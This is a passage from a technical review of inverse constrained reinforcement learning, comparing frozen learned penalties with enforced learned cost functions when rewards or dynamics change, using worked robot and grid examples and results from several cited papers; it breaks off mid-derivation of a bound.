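The main experiments use four seven-by-seven grids, each with a different arrangement of forbidden squares. The agent starts in a corner and can move in eight directions. It earns a reward only at the goal, and entering a forbidden square costs 1. In the source environments, the goal is worth 1 and the agent moves randomly 5 per cent of the time. In the target environments, it moves randomly 10 per cent of the time, and the goal is worth 2, 7, 7 and 15 on the four grids.

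Yue and colleagues trained both learners in the source environment, using three random seeds, and then tested the learned reward corrections and cost functions in the target environment. The reward corrections led to policies that entered forbidden squares. With the cost functions, the total cost fell to zero and the reward approached that of a demonstrator who knew the true constraint.

Because all of the reward is at the goal, making the goal worth k times as much has the same effect on behaviour as dividing the correction by k. The change in reward alone therefore reduced the four corrections to a half, a seventh, a seventh and a fifteenth of their original strength in the target. A correction that only just worked in the source would fail at any of these strengths. The doubling of random moves is a modest change by comparison, and the experiments cannot show whether it mattered.

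An appendix reports a test in which only the reward changed. It uses the first of the four grids with a soft constraint and a budget of 0.015:

| Value of the goal | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correction | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Cost function | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

By the same scaling argument, the correction stopped working somewhere between 63 and 71 per cent of its original strength. The learned penalty was therefore roughly one and a half times as large as necessary, which is a fair margin, though nobody chose it. The result also suggests that, on this grid, the doubled reward in the main experiment could have caused the failure by itself.

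The appendix has a companion case, calculated rather than tested experimentally, in which only the dynamics change. In that case a learned cost function fails under a soft constraint, so there is no comparison with a penalty.

The last test uses the same simulated Half-Cheetah benchmark and position limit as Hugessen and colleagues. Yue and colleagues trained the reward correction with IRL-Base, the simpler version of the method, and the cost function with a maximum entropy version of ICRL. In the target environment, they multiplied all rewards by 1.1 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the robot's observations. Over three seeds, the correction reached a violation rate of zero sooner than the cost function in the source environment, but it failed to prevent violations in the target environment, and the cost function transferred better.

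This time the reward changed by only 10 per cent, so scaling is a less obvious explanation. But noise in the observations does not change the transition dynamics. The same push of a leg still moves the robot to the same place, but the robot measures its position less accurately. It is also unclear how much the 10 per cent mattered, because Hugessen and colleagues describe IRL-Base as rescaling rewards by their running mean and variance. If that rescaling stayed on in the target, it would have cancelled a uniform increase, and the failure might come from the noise or from the variation between runs that they reported for this method.

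Together, the tests are good evidence that a fixed correction is fragile when rewards grow. This matters in practice because designers often change the reward when they give an agent a new task. None of the experiments changes the dynamics while holding the reward fixed, so the evidence that the correction is fragile to changes in dynamics is still only mathematical.

### Later tests with unfamiliar environments

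A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found similar experiments, but none that changed only the dynamics and compared a frozen penalty with an enforced constraint. The search was not exhaustive, so such an experiment may exist.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) compares several learners in environments they had not seen in training. The paper's own method, inverse logic-constraint learning, infers rules about the order of events, such as "avoid blue regions until you have reached a green one". A genetic algorithm searches for a logical formula that every demonstration satisfies and that the agent's earlier attempts violate. The agent then learns a policy that obeys the formula, and the two steps alternate, much as in the game Kim and colleagues described.

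The tests cover four tasks. In two, an agent moves among coloured regions, and the new environments are larger, with different regions in different places. In the third, a roller has to press on a surface with enough force, and the surface is flat in training but wavy in the new environments. In the fourth, a gripper inserts a peg into a shallow hole without losing contact. The holes tilt by at most 10 degrees in training and by 45 or 90 degrees in the tests. For each new environment, Cho and colleagues trained a fresh policy with the rule or reward the learner had inferred, which is the right way to test whether it transfers.

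Their method had the lowest violation rates throughout. The five baselines included two methods that learn a reward, as well as those of Anwar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, which enforce a learned constraint. All five broke the true rule in more than 85 per cent of test episodes, except that one reward learner stayed within the rule on the wiping task, partly because it often got stuck at the start.

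The methods that enforce a constraint did not do clearly better than the ones that learn a reward, which suggests that frozen weights were not the main problem here. The baselines already had much higher violation rates than the new method in the training environments, before any transfer. Cho and colleagues attribute the constraint learners' failure to their costs, which depend only on the current state and action and so cannot represent a "not until" rule. The two reward learners also had to infer the whole reward, whereas Yue and colleagues' correction starts from a known one.

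Even the best method violated the rule in 63.3 per cent of episodes with the tilted holes, although most of the violations were slight. Cho and colleagues attribute this to their measure, which counts a single bad moment as a violation of the whole episode, and to their Lagrangian training, which softens the constraint in favour of high reward. So a correct rule can transfer well while the agent still fails to follow it strictly. They then used the learned rule to train a real robot arm for four hours on holes at new angles, and the arm inserted the peg while keeping contact. This test enforced a constraint under changed dynamics but did not include a penalty for comparison.

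The 2023 transfer to the Ant with two disabled legs changed the dynamics, but it has the same limitation. The researchers enforced every learned function as a constraint and had no fixed penalty for comparison.

More recent work on constraint learning has mostly studied other questions. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues evaluated their learned constraints in the same environments that produced the demonstrations. From a single Half-Cheetah demonstration, they recovered a position limit of −2.98, close to the true value of −3. A position limit has a clear meaning under any dynamics, so it is a natural candidate for transfer, but they didn't test whether it transfers.

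Research on rewards has dealt with new dynamics more directly, by adding demonstrations. Villin and colleagues choose the dynamics in which the demonstrator acts, and the reward they learn transfers across all the dynamics available during learning. For other dynamics, their guarantee includes a bias that reflects the aspects of the reward the demonstrations didn't cover.

The two-route example with the certain hazard shows why demonstrations under more varied dynamics help. If the demonstrator also takes the detour in the mud, the smallest feasible penalty rises from 4 to 8, which works in both environments. That penalty may still be too small in mud deeper than any the demonstrator has crossed.

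### A frozen correction against an enforced cost

The comparison by Yue and colleagues changes both what the learner infers from the demonstrations and how the agent uses it at once. One agent keeps the correction at its old strength, while the other solves for a new multiplier.

For transfer, Hugessen and colleagues suggested using the learned function as a constraint with a new multiplier, rather than the frozen version. On this basis, they say their method loses nothing in transferability. The failures that Yue and colleagues report don't contradict this claim, because their agents never used the correction as a constraint.

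In the mud, the outcome depends on how the learned penalty is used. A robot that treats its learned penalty of 5 as a cost, with a budget of zero, takes the detour. A robot that uses a cost function from ICRL, with the multiplier frozen at its source value so that the penalty for the hazard is 5, takes the short route and enters the hazard. An experiment to separate the two differences would also train agents for these two combinations, but Yue and colleagues report neither.

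## Turning a learned penalty back into a constraint

Hugessen and colleagues propose enforcing a learned penalty as a constraint in the target environment. They rely on the claim that ordinary IRL learns the same function as ICRL, up to a constant factor. Ordinary IRL returns the product λ*c, and Liu and colleagues argue that recovering c requires finding λ*, which amounts to solving the original constrained problem. They doubt that this is easier than learning a constraint directly.

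The disagreement about λ* can be settled mathematically, mostly in favour of Hugessen and colleagues. But their claim that the two functions differ only by a constant is too strong.

### Measuring the budget in the learned cost's own units

The scale of a cost function matters only under a soft constraint, and even there only in relation to the budget. Write ĉ for the learned function and suppose that ĉ = λ*c, with λ* taken from the source environment. The designer knows neither λ* nor c, but can add up ĉ along each demonstration and take the average, which estimates J(πE, ĉ). If the demonstrator used the whole budget, this average is λ*ε. The designer then enforces

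J(π, ĉ) ≤ λ*ε

Dividing both sides by λ* gives J(π, c) ≤ ε, the original constraint. The two limits allow the same policies under any dynamics, and the designer doesn't need to separate λ* from c.

In the two-route example, the learned function assigns a penalty of 20 to each slip. The demonstrator slips on one trip in ten, so the budget is an average penalty of 2 per trip.

| Dynamics | Learned cost of a short trip | Share of short trips within a budget of 2 | New multiplier |
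|---|---|---|---|
| Source: p = 0.20 | 4 | 50% | 1 |
| p = 0.15 | 3 | 67% | 1.33 |
| p = 0.50 | 10 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Mud: p = 0.20, detour of 12 steps | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| p = 0.05 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

These are the best shares for each environment. The new multiplier is the target's λ* divided by the source's, so it measures how far off the frozen penalty was. In the mud, for example, the penalty should have been twice as large.

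The conversion works even when the learner gets the penalty's scale wrong. For instance, Hugessen and colleagues use a term that discourages costs on demonstrated states, which could shrink the penalty from 20 per slip to 5. At 5 per slip, the demonstrator's average cost is 0.5 and a short trip at p = 0.15 costs 0.75. If the designer enforces the demonstrator's average as the limit, the robot again takes the short route on 67 per cent of trips.

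Liu and colleagues' objection does apply when the budget comes from somewhere other than the demonstrations. Suppose a safety rule in the target allows one slip in 20 trips. The designer can't express this in units of ĉ without knowing what value ĉ assigns to a slip. One recognisable event is enough to fix the scale. If the designer can identify a slip and see that ĉ assigns it 20, they can set the budget to 1 per trip. Without such an event, the designer can only set a budget relative to the demonstrator's, such as half of it.

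The estimated budget is also noisy. In 100 demonstrated trips the robot slips 10 times on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so the estimate is 2, give or take 0.6. With 1,000 trips the standard error falls to about 0.19.

The argument also depended on the demonstrator using the whole budget. If the demonstrations instead come from ground where p = 0.05, the demonstrator takes the short route every time and slips on 5 per cent of trips, half of what the budget allows. Any penalty from 0 to 80 per slip explains this behaviour. If the learner returns 0, there is no penalty to convert into a constraint. If it returns 5, the average penalty per demonstrated trip is 0.25, which becomes the budget. At p = 0.20 a short trip has an expected penalty of 1, so the robot takes the short route on only 25 per cent of trips, although the true budget allows 50 per cent. The demonstrations contain no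 evidence that the demonstrator would have tolerated more slips, so any method that takes its budget from them has the same problem.

### Terms that cancel only under the source dynamics

So far ĉ has been an exact multiple of c. The theorem by Hugessen and colleagues does not guarantee this. It equates the values of two games, but each game can have many solutions, and two learners may return different ones.

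In their appendix, Yue and colleagues give explicit formulas for the sets of feasible reward corrections and cost functions. After some rearranging, the two sets look like this:

−Δr(s, a) = A(s, a) + x(s, a) + φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) φ(s′)

c(s, a) = A(s, a) y(s, a) + φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) φ(s′)

The sums run over next states s′. A(s, a) is the reward advantage of an action over the demonstrator's policy in the source environment. The functions x and y can take any nonnegative values, except that x must be zero for the demonstrator's actions. The function φ can assign any number to each state.

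In the simplest case, x and φ are zero and −Δr is the advantage A. Replacing A's negative values with zero gives a valid cost function, with y equal to 1 for the tempting actions and 0 for the rest. The conversion works perfectly for a hard constraint. But x can be positive for actions that the demonstrator avoided only because they were worse, and a budget of zero would forbid those too. Since x and y can vary between actions, no single constant relates the two sets.

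The terms with φ are more troublesome. Adding them to a reward or a cost is called potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. The formula subtracts φ(s′) at one step and adds it back as φ(s) at the next. In expectation, all the φ terms cancel except the one for the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Demonstrations in the source therefore cannot show whether the learned function contains such terms.

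Under new dynamics P′, the function still contains the old probabilities P, and the terms no longer cancel. Besides the starting value, each policy's expected total now includes

γ E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σ (P′(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) − P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ)) φ(s′) ]

which depends on where the policy goes.

For example, a learner in the two-route problem could learn a cost function that assigns a cost of 20 to each slip, or one that assigns 4 to stepping onto the risky stretch and nothing to slipping. At p = 0.20, both give a short trip an expected cost of 4. They differ by a shaping term, with φ equal to −20 in the slipped state and zero elsewhere. Both are nonnegative, so requiring nonnegative costs would not exclude the second.

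If the designer enforces the second function with its budget of 2, the robot takes the short route on half of its trips whatever the value of p. This is correct in the mud and a little too cautious at p = 0.15. At p = 0.50, the robot slips on 25 per cent of its trips, two and a half times the true budget, although it satisfies the learned constraint exactly. The function assigns a short trip a value of 4 when it should be 10, because the source environment's risk of slipping is built into that value.

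The formula for c also contains the φ terms, so an ICRL algorithm could just as easily return the second function. Shaping is therefore a problem for transferring any learned cost, and is not a reason to prefer ICRL to a converted penalty.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how much this ambiguity matters. They study the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the safety costs and infers the reward. Their demonstrator also receives a bonus for randomness, such as entropy. The constrained problem then has the same solution as an unconstrained one with the reward r − λ*c. They note that one could therefore ignore the constraint and recover the combined reward by ordinary IRL, but they warn that the result may not generalise to new dynamics or budgets.

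Their smallest example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. A constraint limits the second action to three quarters of the time. Without it, the demonstrator would choose that action about 88 per cent of the time. From the constrained odds of three to one, ordinary IRL estimates that the second action's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. A learner given the true difference of 2 can attribute the missing 0.90, which is the multiplier, to the constraint. Without the true reward, a learner can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10.

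An earlier result by Haoyang Cao and colleagues, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite, supports the conversion in one respect. It shows that, with an entropy bonus and no constraint, IRL recovers the reward up to potential shaping. Applied to the combined reward r − λ*c, with r known, it implies that the learned penalty is λ*c plus a shaping term, without the arbitrary surplus x. So under a soft constraint, with enough data and a demonstrator who fits the entropy model, Hugessen and colleagues are right, up to a constant and a shaping term.

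But the shaping term alone prevents reliable transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward generalises to every set of dynamics close to the source, and to any budget, only if the learner recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. The learner never does so if it may choose any reward function and there is more than one state.

They also propose restricting the functions the learner can choose from. If the learner combines a fixed list of features, and no combination can imitate a shaping term or a safety cost, the demonstrations identify the reward exactly. A designer who knows the source's transition probabilities can check this by computing the ranks of a few matrices. In the two-route example, the reward is known, so the corresponding check concerns only shaping. A learner that can penalize only slips passes, but one that can also penalize stepping onto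 the risky stretch fails, because 4 per step minus 20 per slip is a shaping term at p = 0.20. Demonstrations at a second value of p would also resolve the ambiguity. At p = 0.50, for example, the demonstrator takes the short route on 20 per cent of trips, while the wrong function predicts 50 per cent.

### Bonuses and small leftover costs

In the version of the example where the short route always enters the hazard, a bonus of 4 on the detour explains the demonstrations as well as a penalty does. A learner could spread the bonus out as 0.5 per attempted step, which becomes −0.5 per attempted step in a cost function.

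With a budget of zero, this function forbids nothing, because no route has a positive cost. If the designer uses the demonstrator's total as the budget, the robot's average cost must be at most −4. That budget works in the source, but in the mud the detour takes 12 attempts and costs −6. The robot can then meet the budget by taking the detour on two trips out of three and entering the hazard on the third.

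Hugessen and colleagues recommend positive costs partly because they can only discourage the agent from going somewhere. Their basic method clips negative values during training, so the learner must find an explanation that uses penalties. Clipping the function only after training is not a substitute. In this example, it would delete the bonus and leave the robot with no constraint.

Small positive costs cause a different problem. Suppose the learned function assigns a cost of 5 to the hazard and, through approximation error, 0.01 to every ordinary step. The error would hardly affect a frozen penalty, but a constraint with a budget of zero would rule out every trip. The demonstrator's total of 0.08 is also too small a budget, because the muddy detour has a cost of 0.12. If the designer raises the budget to 0.2 to be safe, the robot can enter the hazard on about 1.6 per cent of its trips,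 which makes the prohibition a soft constraint.

### A constraint from what the task reward cannot explain

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023), a robotics paper, carried out a version of this conversion a year before the reduction theorem. Its method starts from demonstrations in which even the task reward is unknown. The designer specifies only which features the task reward may use, such as the positions of a tray and its goal.

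Their algorithm learns one overall reward by IRL and splits it into a task reward and a residual. It looks for the task reward, within the permitted features, whose policy is closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to the policy for the overall reward. The residual is the rest of the overall reward, and the cost function is the residual with its sign reversed. In a new environment, the agent receives a new task reward and solves for a new multiplier, as Hugessen and colleagues later proposed.

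Jang and colleagues also set the budget in the learned cost's units, but per step. The budget is the largest cost that the learned function assigns to any state-action pair in the demonstrations. In the example with leftover costs, the limit would be 0.01 at every step, which allows a muddy detour of any length but still rules out the hazard.

This choice depends on the worst demonstrated step, so if the highest cost the learned function assigned to any demonstrated step were 0.2, the limit would be 0.2 everywhere. Jang and colleagues want every step to be valid, but their objective limits only the average cost over the states the agent visits, so many low-cost steps can offset a high-cost one. In the mud, a limit of 0.2 on the average would let the robot enter the hazard on about 35 per cent of its trips. The rule is also unsuitable when the demonstrator sometimes slips, because the largest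 demonstrated cost is then the cost of a slip, and a per-step limit at that level would always allow slips.

In the main example, a robot carries an object on a tray and must keep it within 15 degrees of upright. The learner received 32 simulated demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. The tests covered 6,000 environments with three types of object, and half of the environments had random start and goal positions. Objects slide and tip differently, so changing the object changes the dynamics. Across tray-carrying, wiping and wall-following, the method's success rates in unfamiliar scenarios were up to 72 per cent higher than those of the next best method compared. It also worked on a real robot arm for tray-carrying and wall-following.

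This is encouraging evidence that a constraint extracted from a learned reward can still work after the physics changes. But the comparison is between complete learning methods, so the 72 per cent doesn't measure how much the new multiplier contributed. The split between task and constraint also depends on the designer's choice of features. If the task features can explain why the demonstrator avoids something, the algorithm could treat the avoidance as part of the task and leave it out of the constraint. Any shaping terms that the task features cannot express would go into the residual.

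### Finding the new multiplier

The usual way to solve for the new multiplier is dual ascent, the feedback rule that earlier let the robot find the right mixture of routes without knowing p. With the learned cost ĉ and a budget b, the agent repeatedly updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η[J(π, ĉ) − b])

where η is a step size. Nobody has to report violations to the agent, since it can compute ĉ from the states it visits and the actions it takes. It does need to try out its policy in the target, or in a simulator that reproduces the target's dynamics.

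The agent may exceed its budget until λ reaches the right value. In the mud, with ĉ = 20c and a budget of 2, λ has to rise to 2. Suppose λ starts at 1, the value that reproduces the old penalty, and the robot updates it after every trip with η = 0.05. A short trip exceeds the budget by 2 on average and raises λ by 0.1, so the robot makes about ten short trips in a row. It slips twice on average during these trips, but the budget allows only one slip. If λ started at zero, the robot would make about twenty short trips and slip four times on average.

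The total overspending while λ climbs is the required rise divided by η, as long as λ does not hit zero on the way. A larger η therefore reduces overspending, but it also makes λ rise more after a single slip. With η = 0.5, one slip raises λ by 9, and the robot takes the detour on roughly the next nine trips. If the old penalty is too heavy, the adjustment is safe. At p = 0.50, with η = 0.05, λ falls from 1 to 0.4 over six detours, and the robot only loses some reward.

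A hard constraint allows no violations, even during a short adjustment period. With a learned penalty of 5 for the certain hazard, a starting multiplier of 1 and η = 0.1, the robot in the mud enters the hazard twice before the penalty exceeds the threshold of 8. A designer who can't accept this has to run the updates in a simulator first, or remove the forbidden actions from the agent's options. Both require knowing something about the target's dynamics, since an action that was safe in the source may now lead into the hazard.

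### Updating the multiplier during deployment

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such updates work while an agent is already in use. Its base method, Safe AD, trains a transformer on recorded learning histories. The trained network then adapts to an unfamiliar task with its parameters fixed, taking its history of states, actions, rewards and costs as input.

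Their addition, A-Lag, trains a second output that predicts the immediate cost of each action. During deployment, it multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λ × predicted cost) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The multiplier λ starts at zero. After each episode, it rises if the actual cost was over budget and falls if it was under, in proportion to the difference, up to a maximum that the researchers set on training tasks.

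These experiments test updating a multiplier rather than converting a learned penalty into a constraint, because the agent observes the true costs. The test tasks also change the surroundings more than the physics. In the grid world DarkRoom and the navigation tasks PointGoal and CarGoal, goals and hazards move from near the centre to near the edges. In HalfCheetah and Ant, simulated running robots face hidden speed limits that did not occur in training. Each deployment also draws a new budget.

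A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments, but its final return was also lower in four of them, by 5 to 7 per cent in three and by 18 per cent on the Ant. The multiplier does not explain all of these differences. When Kwon and colleagues held λ at zero, A-Lag's mean cost on the Ant was 3.54, compared with 4.08 for the full method and 5.55 for Safe AD. Updating the multiplier therefore raised the mean cost on the Ant, although it reduced cost in the other four environments.

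The most relevant comparison here is with a fixed multiplier. For each environment, Kwon and colleagues chose the fixed value on training tasks to get the lowest violation rate (the share of episodes that exceed the budget) without clearly reducing the return. Both versions use the same trained network.

| Environment | Fixed λ | Cost, fixed | Cost, adaptive | Violation rate, fixed | Violation rate, adaptive | Return, fixed | Return, adaptive |
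|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.3 | 3.47 | 3.45 | 19.0% | 18.0% | 0.831 | 0.832 |
| PointGoal | 1 | 10.17 | 9.69 | 13.7% | 13.7% | 0.150 | 0.164 |
| CarGoal | 0.3 | 13.29 | 11.80 | 18.7% | 16.4% | 0.484 | 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | 3.94 | 3.59 | 18.0% | 15.8% | 220.8 | 218.5 |
| Ant | 10 | 3.49 | 4.08 | 17.4% | 18.4% | 274.4 | 286.4 |

The adaptive multiplier has a lower cost in four environments, but the advantage is modest, and negligible in DarkRoom. Some of the advantage may come from a heavier penalty rather than feedback. On the training tasks, the adaptive multiplier peaked well above the fixed value in PointGoal, CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and below it in Ant. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test a fixed multiplier set to the adaptive multiplier's average.

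A-Lag still exceeded the budget in 14 to 18 per cent of episodes, partly because every deployment begins with λ at zero. The first episode therefore has no extra protection, and violations become less frequent and smaller after it. A designer who has a penalty from the source environment could start λ at that value instead. The predicted cost also covers only the next step, so raising λ doesn't help the agent avoid an action whose harm comes later. On the Ant, updating λ rather than leaving it at zero reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0 to 18.4 per cent, but the average excess, counting episodes within budget as zero, rose from 1.56 to 2.23.

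## When the learned constraint fails as well

An agent that enforces a learned constraint solves for a new multiplier in each environment, so it avoids errors from reusing an old one. But it still uses the cost function learned in the source environment, and the source dynamics can influence both the size of the learned costs and which states they apply to.

### A learned cost of 0.85

Yue and colleagues give an example where only the dynamics change. It uses their grid of two squares by five, where the shortest path to the goal crosses a marked square and a longer path goes around it. This time the constraint is soft. Entering the square costs 1 and the budget is 0.8. Every move in the source environment succeeds, so the shortest path is over budget and the demonstrator takes the longer one. The learner knows the budget but assigns the square a cost of 0.85, which explains the demonstrations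 equally well because it is also over budget.

In the target environment, the move into the square succeeds only 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise the robot lands on the longer path. The true expected cost of trying the shortest path is now 0.9, which is still over budget. The learned expected cost is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, which is not, so the robot takes the forbidden path. (The robot reaches the square after two steps, so discounting multiplies the costs and the budget alike by 0.7² and cancels out. The paper prints the exponent as −2.)

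Solving for a new multiplier doesn't help here, because the robot already satisfies the constraint it was given. If the move succeeds with probability p, the learned constraint wrongly allows the path when p is above 0.8 but at most 0.8/0.85, or about 0.94. A learned cost above 1 causes the opposite error. At 1.2, the constraint would forbid the path at p = 0.7, even though the true expected cost is within the budget.

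The demonstrations don't reveal the wrong scale because the demonstrator never mixes the two paths. A demonstrator who was free to randomise would take the shortest path on 80 per cent of trips and use up the budget. With a learned cost of 0.85, the predicted share would be 94 per cent, and enough demonstrations would show the difference. But Yue and colleagues' conditions for soft constraints cover only deterministic demonstrators, who may leave much of the budget unused.

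A designer could avoid the violation by using the demonstrator's own total cost as the budget, as when converting a penalty into a constraint. That total is zero here, so the robot would keep to the longer path at any p. This is safe, but it wastes reward once p falls to 0.8 or below.

Yue and colleagues prove one safety guarantee for soft constraints, but it assumes that the transition dynamics stay the same and that every optimal policy in the source is also optimal in the target. The guarantee therefore does not apply when the dynamics change.

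### States from which failure is inevitable

A hard constraint depends only on which states have a positive cost, not on the scale of that cost. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that which states have a positive cost also depends on the dynamics.

"Failure set" and "backward reachable tube" are terms from control theory. The failure set contains the states in which the agent has already failed, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube contains every state from which no choice of actions can guarantee that the agent avoids failure under worst-case disturbances, such as wind. It includes the failure set as well as states in which the agent hasn't failed yet, such as a car still some distance from the tree but moving too fast to stop or swerve.

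Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall at 10 metres per second. On a dry road it can brake at 7 m/s², so it needs 10² / (2 × 7), or about 7.1 metres, to stop. On ice it can brake at only 1 m/s² and needs 50 metres. (The figures are invented.) The failure set, touching the wall, is the same on both surfaces, but the tube is much larger on ice.

A learner can't tell from demonstrations whether the constraint bans the failure set or the whole tube. A demonstrator who never fails must also stay out of the tube, because failure could follow from there. Staying out of the tube also means staying out of the failure set, which lies inside it. The two bans therefore allow the same policies, so the same policies are optimal under both.

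To show that the learner ends up with the tube, Qadri and colleagues analyse one round of an idealised version of the game by Kim and colleagues. The round starts with an agent that has no constraint. An entropy bonus makes its behaviour random enough to reach every state at least occasionally. A classifier then compares how often this agent and the demonstrator visit each state s, and the learned cost is

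ĉ(s) = log [ ρ_agent(s) / ρ_demonstrator(s) ]

where ρ is the frequency of visits. If the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube and none inside it, this cost is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

Even with an entropy bonus, the demonstrator may not visit every state outside the tube. For example, a car just behind the tree and driving away from it is in no danger, but unless it can reverse or turn very sharply, it can only have got there by driving through the tree. The demonstrator never does this, so it never reaches that state, and the learner forbids it. The learned set can therefore be larger than the tube, by an amount that again depends on how the car moves.

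The experiments use a simulated car and a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car has a nominal forward speed of 0.6 and faces disturbances of up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version can adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction, and a less agile version by up to 0.7. For each version, the learner received about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. The researchers computed the true tubes numerically, on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 combinations of position and heading.

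For both cars, the learned set resembled the true tube, which was larger for the less agile car and close to the obstacle itself for the agile one. Qadri and colleagues think researchers have tended to assume that they were recovering the failure set because the usual test systems are agile. The evidence that the learned sets match the tubes is mostly visual. The paper also reports accuracy scores, but the caption describes these as comparing the learned sets with the true failure set, not with the tubes.

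### When the learned set is too small or too large

Qadri and colleagues reason about how the tubes of more and less agile systems fit inside one another, rather than running a transfer experiment.

If the agent has less control in the target environment than in the source, the learned set is too small. Suppose the learner recovers the dry-road tube and the designer enforces it on ice. The learned set doesn't include a car that is 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, although that car can't stop in time. An agent that plans the whole trip under the new dynamics still avoids this situation, because even if it braked immediately, it would enter the learned set 5 metres before the wall, and a hard constraint forbids any plan that enters that set.

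The result is different if the designer uses the learned set as a filter that checks only the next state. The filter lets the car continue at 10 m/s until it is 7.1 metres from the wall. If the car starts braking there, it hits the wall at about 9.3 m/s.

Qadri and colleagues say that moving a constraint from a moderately agile system to a less agile one makes the agent too cautious. This doesn't follow from their assumptions. A car that enters the dry-road tube on ice is certain to crash, because it brakes less effectively on ice. The states from which it can't avoid the tube are therefore exactly those from which it can't avoid the wall, so a planning agent loses nothing by using the learned set.

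If the agent has more control in the target, the learned set of forbidden states is too large. A constraint learned on ice forbids the car from exceeding 3.2 m/s when it is 5 metres from the wall, although on a dry road it could stop from 8.4 m/s. The car stays safe but drives more slowly than necessary. If the only way to the goal passes through states that the constraint forbids needlessly, the constrained problem has no solution.

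The same thing can happen in the two-route example with a budget of zero. At p = 0.20, a robot that steps onto the short route could slip, so the learner may forbid the whole route. If someone then repairs the ground and p falls to zero, the ban makes the robot lose 4 per trip without preventing any slips.

Some changes help the agent in one respect and hurt it in another. If the wind now blows from the left instead of the right, the learned set is too large on one side of the tree and too small on the other.

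In all of these cases, a planning agent stays safe if the learned set contains the whole failure set, and the worst outcome is that the constraint is too strict. A fixed penalty, by contrast, can let the robot into the hazard. This advantage depends on the learner having found the whole failure set. A learner that puts the cost only at the far end of a forbidden bridge has missed part of it.

### Using the tube as a safety filter

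A filter that corrects one action at a time needs the tube rather than the failure set, so the learned constraint's dependence on dynamics is useful here. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses such a constraint to train a control barrier function, which is positive inside a set of states that a controller can remain in forever. The filter makes the smallest change to each planned action that keeps the system in this set. The largest such set is everything outside the tube, so the paper uses the learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trains a neural network on the labels to serve as the barrier function.

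They compared the resulting filters with filters trained on the true labels:

| System | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, learned labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels worked about as well as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the quadrotor. Part of the quadrotor's gap came from a shortcut in training, and the collision rate fell to 9.3 per cent without it. The point robot can stop instantly, so its tube is just the obstacle, but the learned constraint also forbade distant areas that no demonstration covered.

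The method requires known dynamics, and the researchers tested each filter under the dynamics of the demonstrations. If the designer later fitted weaker motors, the old filter would no longer be reliable. The designer could compute the new, larger tube from the old learned set, for the same reason that the dry-road set still works for a planning agent on ice. The designer couldn't do the same for stronger motors, because the old set doesn't distinguish failures from states that only led to failure.

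### How the loss grows with the change in dynamics

An overly strict constraint reduces reward, and Yue and colleagues try to bound how badly a learned cost function ĉ can misjudge the target environment. They consider an agent that maximises r′ − λ′ĉ plus an entropy bonus, where r′ is the target's reward and λ′ its optimal multiplier. They use this objective to score the policy that would be best with the true cost function. The gap is how far this policy's score falls below the best possible score. It is zero if both cost functions lead to the same behaviour.

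As with converted penalties, the problem is shaping terms, which depend on the transition probabilities and can't be identified from demonstrations in the source. A cost function is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, and the shaping terms form a subspace of all such lists. New dynamics tilt this subspace, so an error that didn't affect behaviour in the source can affect it in the target. The largest principal angle between the old and new subspaces, θ, measures the tilt. It generalises the angle between two planes and is zero when the subspaces coincide.

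Suppose a robot in a safe place can either stay there or take a risk that puts it in a hazard with probability p. It always returns from the hazard to the safe place. A cost function then consists of three numbers, one each for staying, taking the risk and being in the hazard, and the shaping terms form a plane in three dimensions. With γ = 0.9, changing p from 0.20 to 0.15 tilts the plane by about 2 degrees, and changing it from 0.20 to 0.50 tilts it by about 9.5 degrees.

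Their Theorem 5.7 starts from the gap that the same reward and multiplier would produce under the source's dynamics. If that gap is at most ε₁, the theorem puts the gap in the target at no more than

ε = (2/η) max { ½ d² sin² θ, 2ε₁/σ }

Here d is the distance between the true and learned cost functions, ignoring any difference that is a shaping term in the target, and η and σ are constants. The bound grows with the tilt and the error in the learned cost.

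The published proof omits the factor λ′, which should multiply d, and doesn't justify the ½. The definition of d is a more serious problem. In the small example, suppose the true cost is 1 in the hazard, while the learned function assigns a cost of 0.18 to taking the risk and none to being in the hazard. At p = 0.20 the two functions differ only by a shaping term, so ε₁ is zero. At p = 0.50 the learned cost of taking the risk should be 0.45, and d is about 0.149.

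With λ′ = 1, a step in the proof requires d to be no larger than d × sin θ, or 0.025, which is impossible. The step becomes valid if d on the right-hand side is the ordinary distance between the two functions, about 1.016. Multiplied by sin θ, this gives 0.168, which does exceed 0.149. With the ordinary distance as d, the corrected bound is

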